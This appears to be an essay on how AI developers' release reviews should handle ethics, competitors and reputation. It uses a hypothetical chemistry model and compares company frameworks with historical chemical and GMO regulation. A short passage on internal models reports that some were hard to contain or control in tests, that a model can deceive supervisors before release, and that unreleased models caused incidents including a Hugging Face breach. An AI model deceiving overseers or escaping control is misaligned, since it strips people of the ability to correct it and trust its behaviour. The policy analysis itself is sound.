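The assessment in April's card for Claude Mythos Preview takes up nearly 40 pages. According to *Section 5*, a summary of that part of the card, Anthropic thinks some form of experience becomes more likely as models approach human-level cognition. Anthropic also has a practical motive. A distressed model might behave badly, so the assessment is partly an ordinary safety measure. Anthropic included findings from an outside group, Eleos AI Research, and later corrected its account of them to match the latest version of the group's report.

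The card for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, also has a welfare assessment, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in it. An unusual ethical question can evidently become a routine part of a review within a product cycle. The assessment's power over decisions is less clear, because none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns welfare, and a bad result would not by itself require the company to stop. It is also curious that the card has a chapter on possible harm to the model but none on the consent of human bystanders.

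The assessments also show how much depends on who runs them. Claude Opus 5 had to give a probability when asked about its consciousness and moral status. When Anthropic gave it the draft system card and internal documents to read, the estimate fell to between 15 and 35 per cent. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, calls this "stacking the deck", because the documents could steer the model towards answers that Anthropic had already published. But the documents may simply have made the model better informed. An outsider would struggle to tell which explanation is right, and the company that chose the documents also sells the model.

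### Whose ethics?

The obvious objection to including ethical judgements is that people disagree about ethics, and the staff of a company in San Francisco have no authority to settle those disagreements for people in Lagos or Jakarta.

Advocates reply that the decision to release a system involves ethics even if the review leaves ethics out. If Larch goes on sale, somebody has decided that the benefit to patients justifies the risk to bystanders. That decision will affect people in Lagos whether or not anyone writes it down, but writing it down at least lets them argue with it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks leaving ethics out is neutral. It does not show that reviewers should make the final decision, but most advocates don't need to claim that. An ethics section could set out who bears the risk, what those people have agreed to, and which moral views would count against release,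 then leave the decision to someone with a mandate to make it.

The backgrounds of the people who write such a section will affect what they notice. Stanford's panel drew on nine fields, from anthropology to medicine, but everyone on it was a Stanford professor. Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of affected communities an obvious limitation. Some European parliaments have tried to address this by bringing in ordinary citizens.

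A related doubt is whether ethical expertise exists at all, since it is harder to show that a philosopher is wrong about consent than that a chemist is wrong about a compound. The Stanford results suggest that people trained in ethics and social science are good at spotting what others overlook, but less helpful in weighing it. One medical researcher complained that the panel never helped to decide whether a project's benefits outweighed its harms, which was the hard part. A narrow group of specialists can sometimes find a fault that a broad committee would miss, so a blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute goes too far in claiming that no safety-critical field has ever learned more about a tool's safety by narrowing the expertise it draws on. But the claim is a fair warning against assuming that the people who understand the model also understand the hospital where it will work.

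### Approval for a decision already made

The most worrying objection for advocates is that an in-house ethics section may serve mainly to make a release look respectable. Stanford's record gives some grounds for concern. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals, and 73 per cent of the researchers surveyed thought the review had made public criticism of their project less likely. When one team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work, the panel asked what would stop oppressive employers from misusing them. The team's first answer dealt only with data protection, and in the end the panel settled for a promise to explain the privacy features in future papers, which an employer could ignore.

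A perfect approval rate does not prove that the panel's review was a formality, since its purpose was to improve projects, not reject them. But older ethics boards have had trouble with review becoming a formality. People learn what to write on a form once it exists, and Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) observe in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that some researchers now treat ethical approval as a box to tick.

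Some critics on the left fear that ethics would lose its force if it became part of safety reviews. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* warns that treating social harms as a part of AI safety could turn them into a matter of standards and reporting requirements, while the surveillance and weakened labour that make AI profitable go unchallenged. For example, a review of Larch might record that hospitals will dismiss pharmacists but do nothing to prevent it.

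Advocates can respond by making the ethics section harder for the company to control. Outsiders could write it and publish it without the company's approval, and the chief executive could be required to answer it in writing before release. These changes would limit the company's freedom, so its willingness to accept them is a reasonable test of whether it wants ethical advice or only the appearance of it. Dawson and colleagues propose another safeguard for research in general: reviewing projects again afterwards. A year after Larch's release, reviewers could find out who had been hurt. If the ethics section had focused mostly on harm to bystanders and the injured turned out to be hospital patients, the company would know whom to consult before training the next model.

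## The case for including strategic and reputational judgements

An ethical review covers the people who might get hurt if a company sells a model, and a strategic review adds those who might get hurt if it doesn't. Customers who can't buy Larch will still want help with chemistry, and some of them will go to a competitor. If that competitor is careless, withholding Larch could leave the world in more danger than selling it. Reviewers who look only at Larch's own risks would miss this.

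### When holding back makes things worse

Larch's reviewers estimated that its release would raise the yearly chance of a mass poisoning from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Suppose a rival is working on a similar model with weaker safeguards, whose launch would add another 5 in 100,000. The rival is 80 per cent likely to launch if the company withholds Larch and leaves the market open, but only 20 per cent likely if the company releases it. Withholding then gives an expected risk of 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5 in 100,000, while release gives 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 4. Release is therefore the safer choice, although a reviewer who considered only Larch would conclude that it tripled the risk.

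That result depends on how much Larch changes the rival's plans. If the rival is still 80 per cent likely to launch even if Larch is released, release gives a risk of 3 + 4 = 7 in 100,000, while withholding gives 5. With these figures, releasing Larch makes people safer only if it cuts the chance of a rival launch by more than 60 percentage points. So "someone worse will do it anyway" is a bad argument for release, because Larch's risk would then be added to theirs.

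A defender of release could answer that Larch would at least take customers from the rival. That would reduce accidents, which happen to ordinary customers. It would do much less to prevent deliberate poisoning, because a poisoner looking for weak safeguards will choose the rival's model however many hospitals buy Larch. Releasing Larch might even encourage the rival by showing that the product is possible and that people will pay for it.

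Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a longer-term version of the strategic argument. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, the company argues, careless developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument assumes that the safety research is worth more than the pressure Anthropic's own releases put on everyone else, which is very hard to measure. The pause in general releases that the company announced on 30 November may provide some evidence, if rivals with weaker safeguards pick up its customers.

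### Small additions to a growing total

Reviewers who weigh strategy also consider models already on the market. A poisoner who can get a recipe from a rival's model gains little by getting it from Larch, so the risk Larch adds may be small even if its abilities are alarming.

Many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose existing models put the yearly chance of a mass poisoning at 10 in 100,000, and every developer follows the rule that a new model may add no more than a tenth to the existing risk. If each release adds the full tenth, the first takes the risk to 11 in 100,000. Reviewers then compare the second release with 11, not 10, and the third with 12.1. By the twenty-fourth release the absolute risk is about 98 in 100,000, almost ten times the original, yet all 24 teams of reviewers could truthfully report a marginal risk of only 10 per cent. Four companies that each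 release six models a year would reach that level in twelve months.

Reviewers could catch this by comparing every model with the same fixed baseline. OpenAI does so in one part of its Preparedness Framework. To decide whether a model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, the company asks how much the model would help a novice who already had every tool available in 2021, so a competitor's release in 2026 can't change the comparison. But when OpenAI's internal advisers decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough, they also consider the risk from other developers' models, which changes as those developers release new ones.

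A company can therefore use two baselines in the same document, and readers may not notice when it switches. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five developers' frameworks with international risk management standards. They recommend that anyone who defines risk as marginal state the baseline, and that developers who weigh the remaining risk against the expected benefits explain how they do so.

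### What three developers allow themselves

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own requirements for a type of risk if it can "rigorously confirm" that a competitor has released a model that is dangerous in that way without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the idea the day after OpenAI published the framework.

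The promise to remain more protective than the competitor is weaker than it looks. If OpenAI blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a careless newcomer blocks 50 per cent, OpenAI could drop to 51 per cent and still keep that promise. The condition about overall risk would prevent such a drop, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. The clause may change, since OpenAI has been rewriting the framework, most of which, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), dates back to 2023.

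Anthropic handles competitors differently. It separates what it plans to do regardless of what happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If it justifies going ahead by comparing itself with competitors, it must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk others already pose. In the example of the 24 releases, this promise would help the most, because somebody would have to write down the 98.

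Anthropic has also promised to be stricter in some circumstances. If it has, or will soon have, a model that passes its threshold for automated research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary. In the case that worries it most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, Anthropic does not promise to delay, though it says it would strongly consider a pause.

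Google DeepMind gives itself more discretion than either. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presents some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good if only one company adopted them. Its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. Google DeepMind can therefore wait for other companies to act first, while OpenAI has to confirm that a competitor has been careless before it relaxes any protections.

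The companies also treat benefits differently. Anthropic has to weigh them against the risks, while OpenAI's clause on competitors doesn't mention them. Anthropic's approach is more open, but it can count its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy as a benefit, and a company that considers its own survival at the frontier a public benefit will seldom conclude that it should fall behind.

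### Twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compares what twelve AI companies had promised. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They took 65 criteria from a proposal based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, and grouped them under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept.

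On each criterion, a company could score from 0 per cent, for a framework that didn't mention it, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment. A commitment worded "we will" scored higher than one worded "we may consider". One researcher first scored three of the headings and another scored governance, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency. Some criteria counted for more than others, but the four headings had equal weight. Anthropic's 26, 21, 41 and 49 per cent therefore averaged 34, the highest overall score. OpenAI scored 33 per cent, Google DeepMind 20 and Cohere, in last place, 8, with a median of 18 across all the companies.

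Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could allow standards to weaken collectively over time. Each company could justify lowering its standards by citing the others. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, but they don't show that these comparisons were the cause. The warning is more serious because all twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Comparison with rivals is fairly harmless if a company also has a firm ceiling on absolute risk, but without one, the comparison may be its only limit.

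The scores don't measure whether a company keeps its promises, or whether a process it describes is any good. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involved judgement, and that their organisation had helped G42, which came third, to write its framework. They also scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. The new version moved further towards comparing Anthropic with its competitors but also introduced the duty to report absolute risk, so it isn't clear whether a new assessment would score it higher or lower on this point.

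### An answer the employer wants to hear

In-house reviewers who conclude that release is safer than restraint will please almost everyone they work with. The sales department gets a product to sell, the researchers see their work used, and the chief executive can describe a profitable decision as a responsible one. That is a reason to ask for better evidence than usual, though it doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

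The evidence is likely to be worse than usual. Larch's reviewers can test Larch as often as they like, but they can't test an unfinished model in a competitor's data centre. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell which of its competitor scenarios applies. Small errors can also change the decision. In the first example, release was safer because the rival had only a 20 per cent chance of launching after Larch did. An ambitious manager could argue for that figure or for 45 per cent, at which release gives an expected risk of 5.25 in 100,000 and withholding becomes the better choice.

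Outside evaluators could help, because one that works with several developers has a better view of the competition than any single developer. So do government testers, some of whom have evaluated both foreign and domestic models. Strategic work carries risks for a technical body. In the 1980s, the US Office of Technology Assessment angered the Pentagon with a paper on missile defence. But an outside evaluator at least doesn't profit from finding that a release would be harmless.

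Companies could also track how often their strategic judgements prove right. An ethical judgement may never be proved wrong, but a forecast that a rival will release a similar model within three months can be checked when the time is up. If a company has justified ten releases by predicting that a careless competitor would release a similar model, and this happened only three times, its board should not believe the eleventh prediction. This is a good reason to put strategic judgements in writing. Executives will consider their competitors in any case, and nobody can check their record if they do so only in conversation.

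### Keeping models inside the company

The strategic question became more complicated in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions, reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Researchers had found these models difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

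Using a model only internally looks like a compromise. Members of the public couldn't ask it how to make poison, and the company could still sell some of what it produces, through products for business, science or mathematics, without giving customers the model itself.

But that deals mainly with misuse by customers. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training. A model can deceive its supervisors before it is released, and unreleased models have already caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

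Secrecy also has strategic effects. A company that uses its best model for its own research may pull further ahead, while outsiders have less chance to study the model and know less about what the company can do. Competitors will still notice the results. If a company presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with an unreleased model, for example, every other laboratory would learn roughly what was possible. Keeping a model off the market out of caution could therefore still speed up the race.

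Reviewers who consider only whether to release a model won't assess one that a company keeps for internal use. Existing rules partly fill this gap. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a Critical threshold, whether or not it plans to release the model. Neither requirement settles whether a private company should have exclusive use of such a model.

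Some of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Executives can answer employees who want training to stop with the argument they use to justify releases, that competitors will carry on. The argument has the same weakness here, because it works only if stopping would make those competitors more dangerous. But a careful company that stops alone gives up a great deal for an uncertain gain.

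### Slowing down together

If a company would achieve little by stopping on its own, the obvious remedy is for companies to stop together. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for laboratories to pace frontier development collectively, and for governments to change incentives and help with monitoring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in November 2026 and proposed industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

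Pachocki wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better predictions and, he argues, a more intelligent model. He published OpenAI's own figures as a first step. He wrote that this would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the need for shared standards outweighed that disadvantage. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), agrees that the measure is a good candidate and thanks the company for accepting a real disadvantage.

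This is a strategic judgement made openly, and it weighs the company's own interest against everyone's. If other developers published comparable figures, reviewers would also guess less about how far ahead or behind a competitor was. They would still have to guess about its safeguards, which perplexity doesn't measure, and the most careless developers may be the last to publish anything.

Competition law is another obstacle. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety.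 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

Saying similar things in public is far from making an agreement, and the subscribers may well lose. Still, the suit gives companies a reason to keep strategy out of their reviews. If Larch's reviewers write that the company should hold the model back as long as its competitors hold back theirs, a plaintiff's lawyer will want to use that as evidence. A cautious legal department might prefer a review that never mentions competitors, even if executives keep discussing them in meetings. But a written record could also help a company show that it slowed down because of its own test results. Clear guidance from regulators on what companies may write and discuss would help more than silence.

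### Reputation as evidence

The case for including reputation in a safety review is weaker than the case for including strategy, because embarrassment mostly harms the company itself. But a bad reputation sometimes reflects losses suffered by others.

An example is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. An insider replied in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The insider conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the promise was binding.

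Even if the insider is right about the wording, people had trusted the company to do something and it decided not to. That loss of trust matters for safety because Anthropic's promises about competitors can prevent a race only if the competitors believe them, and they have more reason to doubt the next promise after seeing how the last one ended. Reviewers who expect a decision to damage trust have a good reason to say so.

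Companies also use reputation to enforce their own rules. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals that are not hard commitments, and GovAI notes that the company says missing them would "reflect poorly" on it. Stelling and colleagues hope that public scores will similarly push developers to improve. They also recognise that a company might make impressive promises mainly to look good. xAI, for example, committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually publish them.

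### Reputation as a motive

Concern for reputation could distort a review's findings, because it encourages candour only when the truth is fairly likely to come out. Suppose a fault switches off Larch's filters for nine days, and nobody outside the company notices. The company will lose 10 hospital customers if it discloses the fault, and 30 if it hides the fault and someone exposes it later. If the chance of exposure is 25 per cent, hiding the fault means an expected loss of 7.5 customers, so a company that cared only about its reputation would keep quiet. If the chance is 40 per cent, the expected loss rises to 12, and the same company would disclose the fault.

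Several of Anthropic's rules make that more likely. The company may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees who have read the full risk report from raising safety concerns in public. It must disclose each redaction in the public version. When outsiders review a report, they also judge whether the redactions were reasonable, and they may publish anything except confidential information.

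Anthropic also says it will choose outside reviewers whose reputations give them a reason to be candid. For example, it says they should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and success. This is a weak requirement, because a firm that earned 80 per cent of its income from AI developers could meet it and still be anxious not to offend them.

Larch's reviewers could reasonably report that hospitals had relied on the filters during those nine days and would want to recheck the model's advice. The hospitals need to know that, even if it hurts sales. An estimate of how many customers the company would lose belongs in a memo from the communications department, and the people deciding what to say about the filters are better off making that decision before they read it.

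## The case for separating findings from value judgements within one process

A review can cover ethics and strategy as well as test results, provided that different people write each part and a named person signs the decision. Keeping the sales forecast from the people who decide what to disclose is a small example of this separation. Someone reading a review of Larch written this way could accept the chemistry, reject the claim that bystanders should bear the extra risk, and know whom to argue with.

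American chemical regulators spent the 1980s and 1990s arguing about how far to separate findings from value judgements. France and Norway wrote versions of this separation into their laws on genetically modified organisms, but the French version collapsed.

### Assessment and management in 1983

In the early 1980s, critics attacked American regulators' decisions on saccharin, formaldehyde, asbestos and many other substances. Some of them, including an industry group, wanted a separate scientific body to assess risks. Congress ordered a study, which the National Research Council published in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, widely known as the Red Book.

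The committee behind it defined risk assessment as using facts to establish how a hazard affects people's health. Assessors ask whether a chemical causes harm, how the harm varies with the dose and how much of the chemical people encounter, then describe the resulting risk and its uncertainties. Risk management means choosing what to do about the risk, taking account of costs, engineering and politics. The committee's leading recommendation was that agencies keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between the two.

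The committee rejected the idea of moving scientists into a separate body from decision-makers, because scientists who worked elsewhere would respond more slowly to what regulators needed to know. Moving them would also do nothing about the main problem, a shortage of data.

The committee did not think assessment was free of judgement either. Suppose 10 of 100 rats develop tumours at a dose 1,000 times higher than people receive. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, 1 person in 10,000 will develop a tumour, or 100 people in a city of a million, but if small doses are harmless, nobody will. An assessor can't tell from the rats which assumption is right, and if forced to choose, may well consider which mistake would be worse. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk.

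The committee wanted agencies to make such choices in advance, in written guidelines that allowed exceptions for unusual evidence. It also wanted assessors to state which assumptions they had used and why, and independent scientists to check the major assessments. An AI developer could adopt all of these procedures without reorganising.

### Why the 1996 report went further

Ten years later, D. Warner North, who had served on the committee, said that agencies had arguably gone too far in separating assessment from management. He made the remark at a workshop, and the National Academies published it in 1993.

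In 1996 another committee revised the 1983 model in the National Academies' *Understanding Risk*. Under that model, scientists finished their analysis and then summarised it for officials. The committee called this view "seriously deficient", because an accurate summary is of little use if the scientists have studied the wrong question.

Dioxin was one of its examples. In 1994 the Environmental Protection Agency completed a $6 million reassessment of the chemical, drawing on research that had cost an estimated $1 billion, but still couldn't settle how dangerous dioxin was. Even a firm answer would have given a town only part of what it needed to decide whether to accept an incinerator. The incinerator would emit many other chemicals too, and residents might care more about whether a place with several toxic sites should have to take another.

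The government had also spent billions of dollars studying whether radioactive waste would leak from a proposed store under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Opponents asked why the state should take the waste, since it had no nuclear power plants and had already hosted the country's nuclear tests. There was also no convincing case that the country needed a permanent store so soon. Better estimates of leakage could not have resolved either objection.

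In East Liverpool, Ohio, the definitive risk analysis of a hazardous waste incinerator had to wait for test burns. Some residents feared that by then so much money would have gone into the plant that the government could not refuse it, whatever the results. A safety review that starts after a company has paid to train a model invites the same suspicion.

The 1996 committee thought the older approach had suited an earlier period, when Congress usually decided which harms mattered and regulators only had to establish the facts. By the 1990s, agencies were dealing with local disputes and loosely defined problems, often without such instructions from Congress, and the public trusted many of them less. AI developers are in a similar position. Laws in California and the European Union define some catastrophic risks, but companies still choose most of the questions their reviews address.

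The committee's remedy was to alternate between analysis and deliberation. Analysis uses rigorous methods to answer factual questions. In deliberation, experts, officials and the people affected discuss what to study and what the results mean. A Florida power company had chosen a site for a new plant in roughly this way. Its staff and an outside environmental group discussed the criteria, consultants applied them to the possible sites, and the two groups then resumed their discussion with a shorter list of sites. After five rounds they had a preferred site and two alternatives.

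The committee kept the 1983 distinction, which it still thought helped protect scientists from political pressure and keep the size of a risk separate from the cost of dealing with it. It also insisted that "no amount of analysis" could show whether a 30 per cent lifetime risk of cancer for one person is better or worse than a 15 per cent risk for each of two people. The expected number of cancers is 0.3 either way, so the answer depends on how people think risks should be shared.

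The cases show convincingly that a narrow assessment can fail to persuade people. They are weaker evidence that deliberation improves decisions, though the committee expected it to. The committee argued that people without scientific training may know local conditions or raise factual questions that scientists have missed, and that their participation may reduce conflict. But it thought long, expensive deliberation was only occasionally worthwhile. Companies that release several models a year could reasonably reserve it for the models that differ most from their predecessors.

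### France's two committees

France tried to build scientific and ethical judgement into one institution, the High Council for Biotechnology. The council grew out of a 1998 public consultation on genetically modified crops, which was meant to gather views from scientists and the rest of society together, according to the record of a hearing at the Assemblée nationale. Parliament created the council in 2008. At its launch, the minister Chantal Jouanno called France the first country with a double evaluation, scientific and ethical, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported in *De la thérapie génique aux OGM*.

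The Haut Conseil des biotechnologies had two committees. Up to 40 scientists, in fields from genetics to statistics, assessed risks to health and the environment. The economic, ethical and social committee had 33 members besides its president, including elected politicians and representatives of employees, professional bodies, consumers and environmental groups. According to the council's *Rapport d'activité 2020-2021*, ministries, members of parliament and various associations could submit questions to it. The scientists wrote an opinion, the social committee wrote a recommendation, and the government received both together.

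The social committee had no part in much of this work, because a group of the scientists alone gave opinions on experiments confined to laboratories. The council produced about 4,000 such opinions, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale.

When both committees did take part, they could work quickly. In the summer of 2020 the government wanted advice on a draft decree about which plant-breeding techniques should fall under the GMO rules. The two committees discussed their drafts at a joint meeting on 24 June. The scientists met again on 29 June and shared their text with the social committee, and the scientists' president explained it and answered questions. The social committee met on 1 July to finish its own text, and the government had both texts on 7 July. The committees wrote separately but talked to each other, much as the American committees had recommended.

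But the social committee never agreed on a method. Jean-Christophe Pagès, who chaired the scientific committee, wrote in the council's last activity report that the social committee should ideally have examined the consequences both of using a product and of not using it. Applications for European approval also lacked the data for this.

### How the French council came apart

The dispute that most divided the council began with a scientific document. In February 2016, while the European Commission was considering whether GMO law covered new techniques for altering plant genes, the council published notes on those techniques from both committees. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the scientists' conclusion concerned techniques whose products are indistinguishable from other plants of the same species. That is a biological description, but it was bound to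 influence the argument over which plants the law should cover.

One of the scientists, Yves Bertheau, disagreed with the note and resigned. Bertheau (2016), in *Notes circonstanciée quant au fonctionnement du Comité scientifique du HCB*, gave his account of how the committee had handled it. Les Amis de la Terre, the French branch of Friends of the Earth, accused the council of censoring a dissenting opinion about unintended genetic effects. According to Meunier (2016), in *Nouveaux OGM*, the council's president, Christine Noiville, replied that she had offered to publish Bertheau's dissent and he had refused. The social committee's vice-president also resigned over the quarrel, in a letter mentioning that eight organisations had suspended their participation (de Kochko, 2016).

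These accounts are partisan, and it is hard to tell from them who behaved badly. But some of the people meant to weigh the findings no longer trusted them, and negotiation seems to have determined whether a dissenting scientist's view appeared. If the council had published every dissent automatically, there would have been much less to fight about.

The government then left posts unfilled. The social committee's president left in October 2017, and nobody replaced him. Noiville left at the end of that year, and Pagès became acting president of the whole council while still chairing the scientific committee.

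By 2020 the government wanted to close the council. In the parliamentary question *Haut conseil des biotechnologies* that March, the deputy Chassaigne passed on a complaint from ten civil society groups. They said the government had failed to appoint a president and was then using the council's inability to function as a reason to abolish it. The government answered in October that the council had not fully met its aims, citing its many resignations. The government planned to separate the assessment of risks and benefits from ethics and public debate to make the scientific experts more independent.

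Both sides had a point. The quarrels and resignations began before the vacancies, so the lack of a president can't explain everything. But the social committee could still write a recommendation in July 2020, nearly three years after its president left, and nobody asked it for anything after that.

The Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Ordonnance no 2021-1325 du 13 octobre 2021 réformant l’évaluation des biotechnologies* (2021) divided the council's work. Anses, the national agency for food and environmental safety, must now assess the risks of releasing a GMO, and it may add a socio-economic analysis. The national ethics committee may consider ethical problems, and a council representing economic and social interests may give its views. An expert committee attached to the research ministry took over the laboratory cases. Inf’OGM (2022), a group that monitors GMOs, complained that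 four bodies now did the work, largely out of public view.

France therefore kept the scientific assessment compulsory and made the rest optional. It also moved economics, which the old council had grouped with ethics, to the scientific side, where Anses now handles it alongside toxicology.

### Norway's legal test

Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993 requires people to produce and use GMOs in an ethically justifiable and socially acceptable way. When the authorities decide whether to allow a release, they must also give considerable weight to whether it will benefit society and promote sustainable development. Scientists assess the risks to health and the environment, the Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board advises on ethics, social benefit and sustainability, and the government decides. The government can therefore refuse a crop that passes every safety test if it falls short on the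 other criteria.

This arrangement is harder to neglect than the French one, in which ministers could stop consulting a committee. Norwegian officials would have to apply the law even if the Advisory Board disappeared.

Putting these questions in a statute does not make them easier to answer. Companies usually prepare their applications for the European Union, whose rules concentrate on health and the environment, so Norwegian assessors have often had little information about sustainability. Pagès described the same gap in France. The criteria are also vague. For example, people can reasonably disagree about whether rapeseed that tolerates a weedkiller benefits society if it saves a Canadian farmer money but does nothing for anyone in Norway. The Advisory Board often divides on such questions and publishes both majority and minority views. The French council would have benefited from doing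 the same in 2016.

### A separated review of Larch

Someone has to decide how much risk is too much before anyone can write such a review for an AI model. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that regulators should decide this through a democratic process. In American aviation, for example, the regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues found that AI developers were setting their own limits implicitly, through the safeguards they chose, and that outsiders could rarely tell what those limits were.

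Reviewers can combine a risk limit with test results to work out how effective the safeguards must be. Suppose that Larch without safeguards would add 40 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a mass poisoning. If the limit is an extra 2 in 100,000, the safeguards must remove 95 per cent of the added risk. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, they must remove 97.5 per cent. The engineers need better safeguards to meet the stricter limit, but the testers' findings stay the same.

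Campos and colleagues want a named person responsible for each risk, with board oversight and an independent audit. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that companies specify who takes part in the evaluation and list their options in advance, such as releasing a model, strengthening its safeguards or stopping development. The one-page review below combines these ideas for Larch. It sets out options without recommending one, as the US Office of Technology Assessment used to do.

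| Part | Author | Entry for Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Company testers and two outside chemists, 2 March | Larch gave workable routes to 7 of 20 toxic compounds with safeguards off and to none with them on. A true success rate of up to 14 per cent remains possible. General release would raise the yearly chance of a mass poisoning from 1 to 3 in 100,000 (plausible range 1.5 to 9). Release to vetted laboratories would raise it to 1.5. One outside chemist thinks 9 is more likely than 3, and her reasons are attached. |
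| Values at stake | Panel of five, three from outside the company, 9 March | Patients would gain from new drugs. People who have never heard of Larch would bear most of the risk of poisoning. The panel voted 3 to 2 that general release would be unfair to them. Both opinions are attached. |
| Strategic assumptions | Policy staff, 9 March | A rival's model would add another 5 in 100,000. The rival has a 20 per cent chance of launching if Larch goes on general release, 60 per cent if only vetted laboratories get it, and 80 per cent if nobody does. Nobody here has tested the rival's model. |
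| Options | Review secretary, 10 March | General release: 3 in 100,000 for Larch alone, 4 with the rival included. Vetted laboratories: 1.5 and 4.5. No release: 1 and 5. |
| Decision | Maren Okoye, chief executive, 12 March | Vetted laboratories only, for three months. "I give the forecast about the rival little weight, because we have no tests behind it. I accept the remaining risk because the laboratories expect to find treatments sooner. I will decide again on 12 June." |

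The two sets of figures in the options row rank the choices in opposite orders. Keeping Larch off the market ranks first if only Larch is counted, but releasing it to everyone ranks first if the rival is counted too. The whole case for general release therefore depends on guesses about a model nobody at the company has tested. A reader could not have seen this if the review had given only one combined figure for each option.

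Okoye chose an option that neither ranking puts first. She may be wrong, but a critic can see which judgement to dispute. Someone who trusts the forecast about the rival should object to her caution, and someone who agrees with most of the panel may ask why bystanders should bear even the smaller risk.

### If nobody reads the ethics

A chief executive could sign the decision without reading the panel's opinion. A government can easily ignore a whole committee too, as happened with the French council's social committee. The government left the committee's presidency vacant, then stopped sending it questions, and finally made its subject optional, without having to overrule it.

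A company could guard against this by copying the Norwegian approach and making the question part of the decision. Its release procedure would require whoever signs off on the release to say whether imposing the risk on bystanders is justified and to answer the panel's main objection. Leaving either answer blank would delay the launch, as a missing test would.

Like Stanford's reviewers, the panel would have more influence if it started early. Its members could help choose the tests before training ends, when a request to study contaminated reservoirs as well as toxic compounds would still take little work to meet.

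None of this forces an executive to take the answer seriously. Okoye could write "I have considered the panel's concerns" on every review for years. A board could require more, but only if its members cared about the answer themselves.

### If the findings are written to fit

The opposite danger is that testers, without lying, shape their findings to support a decision somebody has already made. Suppose Larch's testers can count a route as workable if it yields at least 10, 50 or 80 per cent of the intended compound, and that 12, 7 and 3 of the 20 routes meet those respective thresholds. All three counts are accurate, but a tester who knows that the chief executive wants to release Larch could choose 80 per cent and find a respectable reason for it afterwards.

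The 1983 committee's remedies suit this problem well. The testers would choose the cut-off before running the tests, record why they chose it, and let outside chemists check the results. In the Larch review, the findings are also dated earlier than everything else, and a dissenting chemist's estimate appears beside the main one. Together, these steps let readers see what the testers did without having to trust their motives.

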